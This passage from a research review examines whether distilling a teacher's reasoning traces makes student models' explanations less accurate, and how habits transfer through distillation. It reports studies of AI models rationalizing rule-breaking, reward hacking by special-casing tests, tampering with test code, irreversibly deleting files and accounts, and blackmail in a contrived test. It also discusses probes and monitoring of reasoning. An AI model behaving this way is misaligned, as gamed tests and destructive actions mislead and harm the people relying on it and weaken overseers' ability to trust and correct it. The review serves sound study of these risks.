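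The other two judges' results are weaker support than they appear in the table, because those judges left more than half of the steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, their gaps shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. Kimi-K2.6 left only about 9% undecided, and its gap stays near 18 points whichever way those steps are counted. The evidence that the error rate increased is much stronger than the evidence for its level, which depends heavily on the judge. GLM-4-32B flagged 17% of the trained student's steps and Kimi-K2.6 flagged 50%, so the main figure doesn't establish that half of the student's statements are false.

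The clinical expert, who didn't know which model had written each step, ranked the models in the same order as the judge did, and the teacher's rate was by far the lowest at 2.4%. But if the 150 steps were divided about equally between the teacher and the two versions of the student, each rate is based on only about 50 steps, and a 13-point gap between the two versions could easily be chance. The expert's labels are therefore good evidence that the teacher's traces are cleaner than the student's, but only mild evidence that training made the student's traces worse.

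One of the more striking results is doubtful. In steps that weighed possible diagnoses, the error rate doubled from 31.1% to 61.8% when the judge could see the correct answer. When it couldn't, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, on too few steps to rule out chance. The judge that saw the answer probably marked some reasonable alternatives as errors because they didn't match the answer it was given.

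### Better answers without better reasons

Most of the accuracy gain came from questions the student could already nearly answer. Before training, the student answered each question 64 times. On 196 questions, the right option was its second most common answer, and training made it the most common on 123 of them. On 48 other questions, none of the 64 answers was right, and the student got only seven of these questions right after training.

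Moving a vote from one option to another takes much less medical knowledge than writing a correct explanation. If the right option is iron-deficiency anaemia, the student could write that a lack of iron makes red blood cells larger than normal, when it makes them smaller, and still pick that option because the patient is tired and has been losing blood. It could also rule out another option for a false reason. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They say that a single answer letter only weakly constrains a detailed explanation, and that a capable student can learn to sound like an expert before it has the knowledge to get each claim right.

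They also tested whether the student had started to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. They stopped traces at successive steps and measured the probability the student assigned to its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, that probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one, and the trained model also settled on its answer later. So the extra errors don't seem to come from justifying an answer already chosen. It is still unknown what in the training causes them.

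### Where the effect stopped

The next table lists the other comparisons. Accuracy is for one answer per question, and every step-error rate comes from Kimi-K2.6. MedMCQA and MedBullets5 are also sets of medical questions, GSM8K is grade-school mathematics, and ARC-Challenge is grade-school science.

| Student and test | Accuracy | Step-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
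| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Larger students also got worse, but by less. Mistral-7B improved on both measures, presumably because it was so much weaker to begin with that imitating the teacher helped it get facts right as well as answers. That improvement is uncertain, though, because the judge left 14.9% of the trained Mistral's steps undecided, compared with 0.1% before training. If all of those steps were wrong, the improvement would disappear.

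On the science questions, the error rate hardly changed. The model had little room to improve, and its explanations were short and closely tied to the answer.

Mathematics is harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a limit of the effect because the teacher's steps were worse than the untrained student's (8.8% wrong against 6.7%), so the student was not learning from a cleaner source. But the trained student was worse than the teacher too, and its error rate rose by about the same proportion as in medicine. The increase looks less alarming in absolute terms, since wrong steps per solution rose only from 0.59 to 0.62 while correct steps fell sharply. The judge also left 13.5% of the trained student's steps undecided. Mathematics may therefore show a mild version of the medical effect, or none.

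### How far this carries to code

Nobody seems to have published the same before-and-after audit for code, so any answer has to rely on the explanation rather than data. The coding task most like MedQA is deciding whether a program contains a bug, where a correct verdict can also rest on wrong reasons. Training on a teacher's correct verdicts could plausibly affect a student's bug reports the way it affected Qwen3-8B's diagnoses.

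Writing a program is different because the output is long and the tests check it in many places. An error in a step that leads directly to a line of code will often break the program. If a coding student's reasoning gets worse at all, it will probably be mainly in the steps that tests barely constrain, such as claims about speed or reasons for dropping another approach.

Two features of the medical study also limit the comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran with extended thinking off, so its traces were short explanations of under ten steps, unlike the long traces of many coding teachers. Jiang and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their results don't show whether full fine-tuning has the same drawback.

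The medical result does weaken the common assumption that a student trained on valid traces will write valid traces. The small models described earlier are also evidence against it, because they were trained only on valid arithmetic traces but wrote invalid ones on problems longer than those they had trained on.

### Habits that pass through acceptable answers

A student can also learn its teacher's way of arguing. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used as the teacher a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles. It answered dilemmas that offered a guaranteed option and a gamble, and it sometimes rationalized its choices. For example, if a rule requires taking the guaranteed $50, a rationalizing model might choose a gamble on $120 and argue that the rule is only for people who can't afford to lose.

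The teacher produced three training sets: one of dilemmas that allowed either option, one of dilemmas with a rule requiring the guaranteed option, and one of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. The original Qwen3.5-9B produced three matching sets, and Koghuashvili trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each of the six. Students of the rationalizing teacher learned to rationalize breaking the rule, and this could happen even when they had trained on the dilemmas that allowed either option. A filter that removed rule-breaking answers would have kept every example in that set. Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also learned to rationalize breaking the rule.

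This is an informal post about a teacher deliberately trained to behave this way, so it doesn't show how often ordinary teachers pass on such habits. The students also saw the teacher's arguments for gambling and may simply have imitated them.

An earlier experiment found something similar in code. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing special cases for the tests. They sampled ten attempts per problem, kept only honest solutions, deleted the encouragement from the prompts and trained several models on the remaining 146 examples. GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after standard training, which kept the encouragement in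 the prompts.

The code in those examples contained no cheating, but the reasoning showed the prompt's influence. Half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as incorrect. The student may have learned to cheat from these passages, but the experiment did not check this by training on the answers alone or on rewritten reasoning.

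A student may learn to cheat even if very few of the kept programs do. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that tests their solution. Students learned to tamper when as little as 1% of their distillation data contained examples of tampering.

A student can also pick up a teacher's other habits from text that has no visible connection to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out 400 tasks that called for no deletion. They discarded every record containing any of 25 patterns such as "remov" or "wipe", and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.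 The students' rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. In a simulation that carried out their actions, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

The training method may matter a great deal here. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is typically absent under full fine-tuning but can be strong with LoRA, the method Dang and colleagues used. Some habits don't transfer. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained student models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is heavily censored on topics sensitive in China, and found no similar censorship in the students. Their company released one of the student models, so it had an interest in that result.

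### Reading, monitoring and reusing the student's traces

Readers of the student's reasoning get little warning that it has become less reliable. In the medical study, the student's confidence matched its accuracy better after training, which would normally be a reason to trust it more. The amount of cautious wording barely changed. Both before and after training, a step with a word such as "may" or "possibly" was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than a step without one. A doctor can therefore use cautious wording to decide which step to look up first, but can't tell from it that the whole trace contains more errors.

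A student that rationalizes poses a different problem for people who monitor reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because its traces contain respectable reasons for bad choices. Its internal activations may be more informative. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a hint test like Anthropic's and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations. The probes could predict motivated reasoning before the model wrote anything, including in cases that are hard to detect from the text. A developer who can't access a closed teacher's activations can still probe the student's.

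Results from probes for factual errors are less convincing so far. Jiang and colleagues trained one that ranked a wrong step above a correct one about 82% of the time in both versions of the student. But a probe trained on shuffled labels reached about 60%, and part of the remaining difference arose because later steps are wrong more often.

The largest risk comes from reuse, because the student may later write training data for another model. Of the trained medical student's 1,273 audited traces, 943 ended in the right answer. Keeping only those would lower the step-error rate from 50.3% to 40.5%, which is still more than twice the original teacher's. The next student would learn from much worse explanations than this one did, even though all of them would have passed the filter.

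### Auditing the student

The rules for auditing kept traces also work for a student's traces, but the audit also needs traces the student wrote for the same new problems before training. Without them, the developer can't tell whether training caused the errors. It also helps to include the teacher's traces on those problems and to hide from the readers which model wrote each trace. The audit should report results for passing programs separately and give the number of errors per trace alongside the error rate, since training can change how much the student writes.

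The number of steps to read depends on how large a change the developer wants to detect. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the readers need roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

steps from each version of the student. For the clinical expert's rates of 27.4% and 40.7%, that is about 195 steps per version. A smaller rise, like Qwen3-14B's from 31.5% to 37.9%, would take about 860. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it is safest to take one step from each trace.

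If the student has learned a bad behaviour, removing more examples may not get rid of it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied two odd behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini: confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both largely to the model that had written Gemini's training responses. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviour remained when they dropped the prompts but disappeared when they had a different teacher answer them.
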